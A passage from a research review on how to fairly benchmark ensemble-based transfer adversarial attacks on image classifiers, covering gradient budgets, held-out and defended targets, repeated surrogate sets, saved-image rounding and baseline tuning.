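With four surrogates and ten steps, SVRE computes 360 gradients per image, SMER 160, CWA 80 and the equal-weight average 40. A fair test would fix one number, say 360, and tune each method for that number. The equal-weight average could use nine resized copies of the image per surrogate, or 36 surrogates. Xiong and colleagues found that simply running it for more steps is a poor use of the extra gradients. Forward passes should count too, since AdaEA relies on them.

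A fair comparison needs both CNN and transformer targets that were not used as surrogates. Its averages should exclude the surrogates and any images that the target mislabels without an attack. It should report results for CNNs, transformers and defended models separately, because CWA and AdaEA can improve transfer to one group and reduce it to another.

The defended models in the comparison also need to be strong. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that researchers have mostly tested black-box attacks against weak defences. They find that conclusions from earlier benchmarks do not hold for newer, moderately robust models, such as those on the RobustBench leaderboard, a public ranking of defended classifiers.

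The most serious gap in the existing comparisons is that they don't repeat the test on several random sets of surrogates. Across the four experiments above, SVRE's gain over equal weights has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If the choice of surrogates alone caused that much variation, running every method on the same ten random sets would estimate the average gain to within about four points either way. A single set gives almost no information about the difference between, for example, SVRE and SMER.

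In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) come closest to this design, but they study ensemble attacks that may also query the target. They test 15 attacks on 11 targets, including robust ones, and give every attack the same query allowance. The models in each surrogate set have either similar or varied architectures. They argue that earlier evaluations ignored the choice of surrogates and robust targets, and were therefore too optimistic.

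**Named weights and saved images.** Papers should give the exact version of each network's weights. Wang and colleagues also point out that several studies test adversarial images as unrounded decimal numbers, while a real attacker has to send a file. Saving as PNG rounds each pixel value to a whole number between 0 and 255, which changes it by at most half a level. Half a level is 3% of a budget of 16 but 25% of a budget of 2, which Liu and colleagues (2024) used for their untargeted scaling curves. JPEG also discards fine detail, so it could change the results more.

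Evaluators should tune step size, momentum and the choice of fusion for every method, including the equal-weight baseline, on models that are neither surrogates nor final targets. These settings all affect the baseline's results, and the HEAT and AdaEA papers report equal-weight scores on ImageNet that differ by 28 points for the same surrogate architectures.
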